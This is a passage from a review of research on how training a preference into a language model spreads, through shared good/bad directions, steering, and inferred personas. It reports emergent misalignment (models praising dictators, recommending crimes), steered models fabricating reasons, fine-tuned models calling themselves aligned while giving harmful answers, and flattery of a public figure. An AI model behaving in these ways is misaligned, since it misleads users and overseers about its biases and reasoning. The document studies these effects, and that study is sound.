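Training on music changed GPT-4.1's answers about personal relationships, possibly because a model judges everything on a single internal scale of good and bad. Training it to choose person A in business would then move A toward the good end of that scale, which would also raise its ratings of A as a cook. This is close to Thorndike's idea of a general impression, but he had only the officers' ratings to work from, whereas researchers can examine and change a language model's internals.

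### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in layers. It represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer adjusts and passes to the next. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a freely available model, has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each list. The activations at the last layer determine which words the model is likely to produce next.

One activation rarely means much alone, but some combinations do. A direction is a set of weights for combining activations. For example, if a model had only two activations, with values 2 and 1, their position along a direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An evaluation direction is one along which things the model treats as good have high positions and things it treats as bad have low positions. Directions that separate "yes" from "no" also count, because they are often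 hard to distinguish from directions that separate good from bad.

Finding such a direction proves only that the activations contain the information. To learn whether it can affect the model's answers, researchers use steering, which adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + aV$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *V* is the direction, and *a* sets how far to move *h* along *V*, with negative values moving it the opposite way. Researchers often repeat the test with random directions of the same length, since any large change to the activations might change an answer.

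### From opinions to the alphabet

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for an evaluation direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then calculated the direction along which its activations varied most across 134 statements, about half of which it supported. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answer. None of the other main directions had a correlation above 0.3.

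They then steered the model along this direction in tasks that had nothing to do with its opinions. When it judged whether news headlines were positive or negative, its answers shifted the way they steered it. When it chose between two words without any context, steering strongly affected its choice in pairs like "correct" and "incorrect" (an estimated effect of 0.80) but had no detectable effect in neutral pairs like "apple" and "banana" (0.03). There were only 20 neutral pairs, but even the top of their margin of error, 0.08, is a tenth of the effect on the other pairs.

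The result for neutral words limits what a shared scale could explain. A push toward "good" doesn't favor apples over bananas, because neither is closer to the good end. Similarly, a model that became slightly more approving of everything wouldn't favor A over B as a cook. A preference can spread through the scale only if the model attaches a high value to A in particular.

The scale seems to extend to plain facts. Lu and colleagues asked the model whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet and calculated a new direction from its activations. Positions along this direction correlated 0.995 with positions along the one from the opinion questions. Steering could also make the model get such facts wrong, and it then made up reasons to support its answers. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by writing that *i* comes before *h*. When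 they asked it about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered toward "no" and their biological relationship when steered toward "yes".

In many of these tests, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can seem to have produced an answer that was already partly fixed. A sensible-sounding explanation of A's cooking score could mislead in the same way.

Lu and colleagues found the same general pattern in eight models from four families, with between 3 and 72 billion weights.

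### Two zones with identical descriptions

In those experiments, the researchers were still steering the model when it answered. A preference from earlier training has to affect choices when nobody is steering the model. Berg and Kaiser (2026) came closer to testing this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, where they steered a model early in a conversation and asked it to choose later. Valence is how good or bad something is or feels.

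They took 448 short passages, half describing states such as contentment and relief and half describing states such as dread and frustration. They calculated a valence direction as the average difference in activations between the two halves, after removing the main ways in which emotionally neutral passages differed from one another. Then they told a model that it was in one of two made-up places, such as Zone K7 or Zone M2, and asked for a few sentences about being there, six times for each zone. They steered the model along this direction during the turns about one zone but not the other, then switched steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

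The more positive the steering, the more the model favored the steered zone. But positive steering had also made its descriptions of that zone more cheerful, and the model could read them when choosing a zone. So in a second version, the model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished conversation through the model again, steering it only during the turns about one zone. The visible text was now identical in every condition, and the conditions differed only in the cache, where a model stores its intermediate results from earlier text.

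Steering still shifted the choice in five of the seven models. In one sample conversation, OLMo-2-32B favored the steered zone by about 6 to 1 without steering and about 34 to 1 with it. The effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid. Directions for other contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, had smaller effects at the same strength. The two exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In both, the valence direction still did better than all 24 random directions when the researchers combined the "continue" and "avoid" questions, but in Qwen3-32B that result came entirely from the "avoid" question.

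This resembles evaluative conditioning, but Walther's students saw the pairings, whereas these models were shown no sign that anything had happened.

The value seemed to be tied to the zone rather than to the model's own visit. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the conversations so that someone called Maya visited the zones, and steering during her visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering during its own. The ratios of the two effects were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models they tested, though other wordings of the question gave ratios between 0.64 and 1.22. The model's predictions of what a third person, Sam, would choose shifted at least as much as its own choice, even though Sam had never been to either zone. If a preference for a person works the same way, a model that favors A may also predict that a hiring committee will favor A, and that prediction would be easy to mistake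 for a neutral forecast.

Neither version shows that the good feeling spreads to unrelated things. Every choice was between the steered zone and the other one, so a general rise in the model's approval would have canceled out, much as it would have in Walther's experiments. The zones also had no reputation beforehand, unlike a famous person.

### Preferences for tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started from choices instead of feelings or opinions. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as solving a math problem and writing a story, and let each model pick one. They used many such choices to score each task, then found the direction in the activations that best predicted the scores.

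The direction's predictions correlated 0.87 with the scores for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks they had not used to find it. When they left out a whole topic, such as math or fiction, and tested on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87, so the direction captures more than which topics the model prefers. It also separated true statements from false ones, although they had found it using only choices between tasks.

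The direction also tracked preferences the researchers added. When they put "You adore cheese" in the prompt, tasks about cheese scored higher along it, and these shifts correlated about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to mention an interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the matching task's score rose more than that of any of the other 49 tasks.

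Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the direction to the text of one and subtracting it from the text of the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task was about 1% when they steered against it and about 99% when they steered toward it. Random directions made no difference.

The result most like a halo effect came from a test with long business documents. Some contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition, and others had a routine detail in its place. Gemma normally raised no concerns about the routine versions. When the researchers steered it negatively on just the routine detail, it invented ethical concerns 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered it on a different harmless passage in the same document. Lowering the value of a detail therefore also made the model judge it unethical,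 so the effect spread from one quality to another, though through steering rather than training.

The characters a model plays seem to partly share an internal scale, even though they rate different things as good. Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma prompts describing six characters, among them a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The evil character's preferences correlated −0.15 with those of the ordinary assistant. Yet the direction found in the assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a weak but positive correlation of 0.24, and steering along that direction controlled the choices of all six characters.

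### A toy model of the spread

A small piece of algebra, offered only as an illustration, shows how a shared scale could make a preference spread. Suppose that the model represents each person *e* by a list of numbers *x_e* and scores that person in domain *d* as

$$s_{e,d} = x_e \cdot (g + u_d)$$

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, as in the example with two activations. The direction *g* is the shared scale of good and bad. The direction *u_d* represents whatever counts only in domain *d*, such as knife skills in cooking. We assume that *g* and all the *u_d* are at right angles to one another, so the dot product of any two is zero.

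Now suppose that training raises person *e*'s score in domain 1, business, by changing only *x_e*, the model's representation of the person. The most efficient small change adds a little of *g* + *u₁* to *x_e*. If η is the size of the step, the scores in business and in cooking (domain 2) change by

$$\Delta s_{e,1} = \eta\,(|g|^2 + |u_1|^2), \qquad \Delta s_{e,2} = \eta\,|g|^2$$

where |*g*| is the length of *g*. Dividing the second by the first gives the spread ratio:

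$$\frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + |u_1|^2}$$

The ratio is 0.5 if the shared direction *g* and the business direction *u₁* are equally long, 0.8 if *g* is twice as long, and 0.2 if it is half as long. Nobody else's score changes, so this is spread across qualities. The preference spreads by association if the model represents something partly through the person. If the numbers for A's company include 0.3 times A's own numbers, the company's score rises 0.3 times as much as A's in each domain.

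Training could instead change *g*, the scale itself. The most efficient step adds a little of *x_e* to *g*, and the score of any other person *f* then changes in every domain by

$$\Delta s_f = \eta\,(x_e \cdot x_f)$$

A change in the judge raises the scores of people whose numbers resemble *e*'s and lowers the scores of people whose numbers point the opposite way, even if they have no connection to *e*. It could also affect an anonymous essay if the model scores essays on the same scale. People linked to *e* may also resemble *e*, so an experiment that tested only them couldn't distinguish a change in the judge from spread by association.

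Preference optimization trains on comparisons, which changes this result slightly. If the training data always mark A as better than B, the step adds *x_A* − *x_B* to *g*, and anything A and B have in common cancels out. The toy model therefore predicts that the trained model will favor strangers who resemble A more than they resemble the people ranked below A, rather than rate everyone higher.

Real training updates all the vectors at once. If a single step updates *x_e*, *g* and *u₁* together, and all three have length one, the person's score rises by 4η in business and 2η in cooking, so the ratio is again one half. This ratio depends on the vectors having equal lengths, which there's no reason to expect in a real model.

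When training changes only *x_e*, the toy model predicts that a preference should spread equally to cooking, poetry and tax law, because the ratio contains nothing about the second domain. In Graham and colleagues' music experiment, the ratios ranged from 0.09 for the environment to 1.09 for personal relationships. These ratios measure political lean, which is not quite the same as good and bad, but they are very uneven for a single shared scale. Letting related domains share part of their *u_d* would correct the prediction, but *g* would then explain less of how the preference spreads.

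### Good, true, or just "yes"?

The direction that Lu and colleagues found may encode agreement instead of value. They measured activations just before the model answered, and "support", "right" and "positive" are all ways of saying yes. In seven of the eight models, positions along the direction matched the model's own answers about the alphabet better than they matched the correct answers. On a measure where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance, the direction in Gemma-2-9B scored 1.00 for the model's own answers and 0.71 for the correct ones. The researchers describe the direction as a signal for assent and expect it to have little effect on plain calculation, where the model doesn't endorse or reject anything.

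The difference would matter for a preference about a person, A, and it would be easy to test by asking the model whether A is a good cook and whether A is a bad cook. If training pushed A toward "yes", the model should be more likely to answer yes to both questions. If it pushed A toward "good", the model should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

Agreement doesn't explain everything, however. The model preferred "correct" to "incorrect" even when it had no claim to agree with. In the zone experiments, the effect reversed when the model was asked which zone to avoid, and a general tendency to say yes wouldn't obviously favor one zone over another. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found came from choices between tasks, which aren't yes-or-no questions either. But each group built its direction differently and mostly used different models, so we can't be sure that all three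 found the same thing.

Even within one model, the directions for different subjects are less alike than a correlation of 0.995 suggests. That figure compares where claims fall along each direction, and claims that differ mainly in whether the model says yes will fall in a similar pattern along any direction that includes some of that difference. When Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves, the one for opinions correlated 0.64 with the one for facts about the alphabet and 0.56 with the one for good and bad words. Unrelated directions with thousands of numbers would correlate at about zero, so these share a lot but are not identical.

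In the toy model, if the domain-specific parts are equally long, the similarity between two domains' directions equals the spread ratio. Taken literally, similarities of 0.56 and 0.64 would mean that a little over half of a preference spreads. At best, this makes the idea testable. Similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the eight models. Gilg and colleagues also found that directions fitted to different characters had an average similarity of only 0.09, even though each direction predicted the other characters' preferences fairly well.

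Other research also suggests more than one scale. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small models sentences containing good or bad news, such as being accepted or rejected by a PhD program. He copied their activations, one layer at a time, into a run on a neutral sentence and recorded which layer changed the response most. The peak came 14–27% of the way through the model for bad news and 53–66% for good news. The two could still feed into a common scale later, since the early peak may only reflect how easy a word like "rejected" is to recognize. His measure of a negative response also relied mostly on bland words such as "okay" and "noted".

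*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) compared how two models represent emotions such as joy and disgust. The arrangement resembled a map from human psychology, with one dimension for how pleasant an emotion is and another for how intense it is. But the emotions also differed along many other dimensions. Some of those differences are probably noise, but they suggest that good and bad are only part of how a model represents emotions.

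### Does training use the scale?

Steering shows that a direction *can* move a model's judgments. Fine-tuning might still produce a preference by some other route.

To test whether Gemma needs the direction they had found, Gilg and colleagues erased it from the model's activations while it chose between tasks, and 98–99% of its choices stayed the same. Oddly, erasing a random direction changed more choices, between 4% and 25%. Evidently, either Gemma has other ways of choosing, or removing one direction among more than 5,000 is too small a change to matter. Steering barely worked on Qwen-3.5-122B. It moved the chance of a choice by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, though the researchers tried only ten pairs of tasks.

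The evidence from training is more favorable to a shared scale. Berg and Kaiser repeated the zone experiment on copies of OLMo-2-32B saved after each stage of its training. Hidden steering had almost no effect on the base model's choices and a small effect after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the effect appeared during DPO. The valence direction hardly changed, with a similarity above 0.995 between any two stages, so DPO apparently trained the model to choose according to a scale it already had. This is suggestive because a developer could also use DPO to train a model to prefer one person. But OLMo's training covered many subjects, so the result doesn't show that training a model to favor one person would move that person up the scale.

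In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) rewarded and punished models for their moves in a maze with no meaningful content, then calculated directions from the activations on rewarded and punished paths. The punishment direction lined up with negative emotions. Steering along it made models describe themselves negatively, doubt their answers and refuse requests in tasks unrelated to the maze. The results largely held when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

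This is the closest thing to evidence that an arbitrary lesson connects to a general scale. But the broad effects came from steering, and they also appeared in models never trained on the maze. So the scale existed before maze training, and the training used it. These results don't show whether maze training alone changes how a model judges essays or job applicants.

Fine-tuning can disrupt the scale. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to act as a sadist, the original model's direction was almost uncorrelated with the new model's preferences (−0.10). In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the original direction predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the original model's own preferences did. The models differ in size and design, and the characters differ in how extreme they are, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

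Researchers could test for a shared scale directly by training a model to prefer person A in business, then measuring whether its representation of A in questions about cooking had also moved toward "good" along an evaluation direction, compared with a matched control. They could then repeat the training with that direction blocked and see whether the preference spread less. Nobody appears to have done this for a preference about a person. Nadaf (2026) did something similar for emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The directions blocked in that study separated a reckless speaker from a careful one, which suggests that good and bad alone may explain too little.

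## Does the model take on the character of someone who would hold the preference?

After reading a hundred answers that pick person A over a rival, a reader might picture their author as a fan of A or someone on A's payroll, and could guess what that author would say about other subjects. If fine-tuning works similarly, a preference could spread because the model takes on a persona, a whole character who would hold that preference.

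In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this idea and credit it to several earlier writers. During pre-training, a model has to predict text by all kinds of people, real and fictional, so it learns to imitate them. Fine-tuning then shapes the character who answers when a user asks a question. For a training example with question *x* and answer *y*, Marks et al. ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predict that training will make the assistant more like that character. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who used those names probably lived when there were 38.

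The idea resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If *c* is a possible speaker and the training data *D* consist of questions *x_i* with answers *y_i*, then

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the speaker's probability before training, and each factor after it is the chance that this speaker would have given that answer. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Probability shifts toward speakers who would readily have given every answer and away from those who would have been unlikely to give some of them. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation and may approximate it only roughly.

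A shared scale of good and bad would tend to raise A's ratings in every area, whereas a character who admires A as a manager could still think A's cooking is terrible.

### Insecure code and the security course

The hypothesis became prominent because of emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf recounts that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 6% of the time on a preregistered list of 48.

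In the control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user requested it for a computer security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The hypothesis explains this because an honest programmer has a good reason to write flawed code for a class, but no honest reason to secretly put it in a stranger's program. This is a good control because the answers stay the same and only what they imply about the speaker changes.

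The difference doesn't always reappear, however. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same two datasets, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational data 4.5% to 8.0%, so the order was, if anything, reversed. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, where insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly harder than educational code. But this difference was only about 7% of the whole push, and harmless chat pushed the model harder in its first step than either dataset did.

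### Blocking the reckless speaker

Nadaf also tested the hypothesis more directly, by looking for a representation of the speaker inside the model. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference from each domain.

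The four sets of directions overlapped substantially, scoring 0.513 on average on a measure where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. About 82% of the overlap lay outside the directions for writing style, so a reckless tone doesn't explain most of it. The model had not yet had any harmful fine-tuning, so the overlap existed before such training.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while continually removing the shared directions from its activations. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

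This doesn't prove that the model infers a character, because with the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Its score for giving such advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to zero, so there was nothing to spread. The experiment shows that the bad behavior needs those directions to form, but not that the model first learns the advice and then infers who would give it. Removing the directions after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so by then much of it seems to depend on something else.

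Nadaf also removed the same directions from the weight gradient, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and left the activations alone. This barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the intervention, and the model learned its bad advice nearly as well as usual. Activations depend on many weights, so training can apparently move them toward the reckless speaker without adjusting any weights along the blocked directions. The comparison with the first experiment isn't perfect, because that experiment trained seven kinds of weights and this one trained only two.

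The hypothesis also predicts that bad advice in several domains is stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one domain, because someone who is wrong about medicine may simply know nothing about medicine. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains, misaligned answers became somewhat more probable than when four separately trained versions were merged. The model trained on all four domains actually gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for training on one domain, but that difference could be due to chance.

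These characters may come from stories. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied features, which are directions that each seem to represent one recognizable idea. In four models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model misaligned up to 62% of the time or bring a misaligned one nearly back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the hypothesis, but a model could become more deceptive without taking on the rest of a villain's personality.

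### How complete is the character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more harmful answers to some questions than to others, whereas a model that had entirely become a villain should be about equally harmful on all of them. They tested 12 combinations of model and harmful training data on 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training questions. The greater this distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73. That figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so it overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any one answer.

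They then used the system prompt to tell four models to be evil, without any fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the models and averaged about zero. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. This is good evidence against a complete switch, but weaker evidence against an inferred character of some other kind, because the character that flawed code suggests may differ from the one a model plays when told to be evil.

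The form of the training data also mattered a lot. In one test, the researchers rewrote the unpopular tastes Woodruff had used, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, as computer functions that return the same words. Across several such datasets, presenting the content as code instead of conversation roughly halved the misalignment. They also compared how training changed a Qwen model's activations. When both datasets were conversations, unpopular tastes and bad medical advice changed the activations in similar directions (a similarity of 0.80, where 1 is identical). When the tastes were in code, the similarity was −0.12. Perhaps a line inside a function is weaker evidence of what its writer likes, but this explanation is easy to come up with after seeing the result.

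This also limits how far Nadaf's findings may extend. Nadaf found that three separately trained models had changed in nearly the same direction. But all three had learned from bad advice given in conversations, and Li and colleagues also found similar changes with that kind of data.

A model that has taken on a consistent character should also describe itself as that character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned one, even though each gave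 at least one harmful answer in ten tries to most of the test questions.

The versions also differed in which answers they identified as their own. When the researchers showed the insecure-code version one of its answers beside a substitute, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. A model that favors A could similarly describe itself as impartial, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings.

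Training may also damage the model's ability to play any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to fill in questionnaires as various people. After harmful fine-tuning, the models chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when they repeated the same role. In one large model, the internal differences between characters also spanned fewer dimensions than in a version given harmless training. Under this explanation, some broad changes occur because training blurs all the characters together, not because it selects a new one. The contradictory answers in Terry's experiment with sports teams look a little like this blurring.

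### What a speaker believes about themselves

Villains are a special case because developers train models specifically not to be villains. Milder characters are closer to someone with an ordinary preference. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a character with a fixed belief about themselves. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioral therapy, holds that one such belief shapes how a person reacts to events, what they notice and remember, how they explain what happened and whether they try again.

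The researchers used six beliefs in three opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. GPT-4o wrote short replies about everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held each belief. This gave 343 replies per belief (342 for lovable). The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers then trained a separate version of each of ten models on each belief's replies.

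The test was a questionnaire of 96 situations written by clinicians, with one reply for each belief. A model's choice was the reply to which it assigned the highest probability. Training covered only immediate thoughts, while the main test covered five other levels: general statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. At these levels, the models chose the trained belief 16.7% of the time before training and between 31% and 41% afterward, depending on the model.

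Dividing the increase at the untrained levels by the increase at the trained one gives a spread ratio of 0.70 to 1.38, so in some models the increase was larger at the untrained levels. Wu and colleagues measured both changes against the original model, but a neutral control would give the same average here. Each question allows only one choice, so if neutral training makes some beliefs more popular, it must make others less popular by the same total. These ratios aren't directly comparable with a spread from business to cooking, because the levels all concern the same belief.

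Three of the models also had neutral controls, trained on unemotional replies to the same events. In every comparison, the version trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral version. The controls were necessary because neutral training alone raised the rate of choosing "worthy" by 14 to 24 points.

### More than good and bad

The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices on its side, positive or negative, where an even split among three would be 33%. This suggests that the new beliefs didn't spread simply because training made the models more positive or negative. If they had, a model trained on "incapable" should have chosen "worthless" and "unlovable" just as often as "incapable". The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised "worthless" more than "unlovable". The clinicians often confused those two as well.

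The researchers also tested how well different descriptions of the changes, fitted to nine models, could predict the tenth. They measured this with R², the share of the variation that a description accounts for. Valence, meaning whether a reply was positive or negative, gave an R² of 0.30. Adding whether the reply matched the trained belief raised this to 0.40. Valence alone fitted worse because it treats all three negative beliefs alike, which the models did not do. Adding the trained belief's opposite raised R² slightly further, to 0.42. Training on "incapable" made "capable" more likely relative to the other positive replies, so the models partly learned to talk about competence, whether positively or negatively. Valence still accounted for much of the explained variation, and more than half of the total variation remained unexplained.

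If the model takes on the character of the speaker in its training examples, the effect of training should depend on whether the words are the model's own. The researchers trained three models on the same sentences in four forms. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, at the untrained levels.

| Form of the sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
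| Thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam weakened the spread, as the hypothesis predicts, but most of it remained. The thought record is harder to explain, because it was in the first person and still had less effect than Sam's thoughts. Whether the model produces the words as its own side of a conversation seems to matter more than whose thoughts they are.

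The models also answered the questionnaire about Sam and about Jordan, who never appeared in training. Their judgments of Jordan changed by an amount within 2.4 points of the change in their judgments of themselves. Training seems to have changed how the models judge people in general. A model that learned to react like someone incapable also expected a stranger to react that way.

Much of the shift may not depend on the situation. When the researchers subtracted how probable each reply was after the request "Say something.", only 6.1 points of Llama-3.1-8B's increase remained, and the trained belief no longer stood out clearly from the other beliefs on its side. A person who constantly feels incapable might say so in any situation, but the training could also just have made sentences like that more probable.

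The best evidence against that simpler explanation comes from a task without such sentences. The researchers gave the models 817 factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Among the questions that both the incapable and the capable version got right without that option, the incapable version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as the capable one to answer "I don't know" (20.3% versus 3.6% in Qwen3-8B, for example). The two versions knew about the same amount, and the phrase "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 training replies for "incapable". But because the comparison is between opposites, it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the incapable version's self-doubt and how much from the capable version's confidence.

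Wu and colleagues had predicted this effect and had also predicted that the worthless version would be less likely to state its own needs. Both predictions held in all five sets of models they tested. Other predictions were less accurate. For example, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavorable deals more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The versions trained on beliefs gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, so none of this was emergent misalignment.

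### An admirer, an employee and an expert

No one appears to have tested the hypothesis on a preference for one person, so what follows is a prediction. Suppose the answers in the training data always choose person A in questions about running a company. At least three kinds of people might answer that way: an admirer who thinks A is wonderful, an employee of A's company who has an interest in promoting it, and an impartial expert who has compared many managers' records and judges A the best.

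| Inferred speaker | A as a cook | A's company | Anonymous essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admirer | Much higher | Higher | Higher if they sound like A |
| Employee | Little change | Much higher | Little change |
| Impartial expert | Little change | Higher only where the evidence supports it | Little change |

A flatterer would be a fourth possibility, and would explain why Grok called Musk a better communist than Stalin.

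Some invented numbers show how much the choice of speaker could matter. Suppose that before training the admirer has a probability of 0.2, the employee 0.2 and the expert 0.6, and that all three choose A in 95% of business questions. In cooking, the admirer chooses A 90% of the time, the employee 60% and the expert 50%. A control chooses A half the time in both domains. If the training answers contain only A's name, they fit all three speakers equally well, so the probabilities don't change. A then wins 60% of cooking comparisons (0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 50), which is 10 points above the control. The gap in business is 45 points, so the spread ratio is 10/45, or 0.22.

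Now suppose that five of the answers add that nobody else comes close, and that an admirer is twice as likely as either of the others to say this. Together, the five remarks multiply the admirer's weight by 2⁵, or 32, which raises the admirer's probability to 0.89. The preference for A in business is as strong as before, but A now wins about 86% of cooking comparisons, and the ratio is 0.80.

One-sided data could have the same effect even without gushing. An expert would sometimes choose someone else, so every comparison in which A is chosen over an obviously better manager is evidence that the person choosing is not an expert.

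Earlier experiments fit this explanation only partly. The country-music answers in Graham and colleagues' experiment suggested a particular sort of person, and the model's politics shifted to match. A fan of Southern sports teams is also somewhat more likely to be conservative, but Terry's Southern version didn't move to the right of the coastal one.

### What would count against it?

The hypothesis can easily be adjusted to fit results that seem to contradict it. For example, someone could say that the models that did harm while calling themselves aligned had taken on the character of a hypocrite. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that said "3 + 5 = 8" was incorrect and then immediately said it was correct, which no plausible person would do. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a character but lacked the skill. That may be true, but if every failure to fit a character is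 put down to lack of skill, no result could refute the hypothesis. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behavior it explains.

Researchers therefore need to state their predictions before training, and they aren't yet good at it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, point out that there have been too few known examples to tell whether such effects come from an inferred character, ordinary learning that depends on the data, or the geometry of the model's internals. They used an automated search to find 6,575 more. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time when asked to identify a behavior that the data caused, where guessing would give 50%. This low score is only weak evidence that the data didn't point to an obvious character, because the search deliberately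 looked for effects that readers wouldn't expect. A leading language model got 86% right, which suggests that the data contained usable clues.

A fair test for a preference about one person, A, could use three sets of training data with the same questions and the same choices of A. Only the reasons would differ, so that the answers seem to come from an admirer, an employee or an expert. Each set would need a matched control in the same voice but without the preference. If A's win rate on cooking questions rose equally in all three, the hypothesis would be wrong about this kind of preference, or at least unnecessary. It would also be weakened if the spread depended only on how closely a question resembled the training questions, as Li and colleagues' results suggest, or if the employee's version increased the preference for A's company no more than the expert's did.

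## Why does training often make a broad change when a narrow one would do?

A model that prefers person A only in business and a model that prefers A in everything would give the same answers to questions about business, so training data that cover only business fit both equally well. A shared scale of good and bad, or an inferred character, might describe what the broad change consists of, but neither fully explains why training produces it instead of the narrow one.

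Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied this question for emergent misalignment in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). A general solution is a change to the weights that makes a model give harmful answers on many subjects, while a narrow solution makes it do so only on the subject of the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability.

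### Efficiency and stability

A model with only two adjustable weights is enough to explain these measures. Suppose that the weight *g* affects A's score in every domain, while *b* affects only business:

$$\text{business} = 2g + b, \qquad \text{cooking} = 2g$$

Both weights start at zero, and training has to raise the business score to 5. Many pairs of weights would do this, including these three. The size of the change is the square root of *g*² + *b*².

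| Solution | *g* | *b* | Size of change | Business | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |
| Fully general | 2.5 | 0 | 2.50 | 5 | 5 |

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. If the loss is −log σ(business score), it is about 0.007 for all three solutions, so the loss alone doesn't distinguish them. Efficiency is how low the loss gets for a change of a given size. If the narrow solution were limited to a change of size 2.24, the business score would reach only 2.24 and the loss would be 0.10, about 15 times as high as for the mixed solution.

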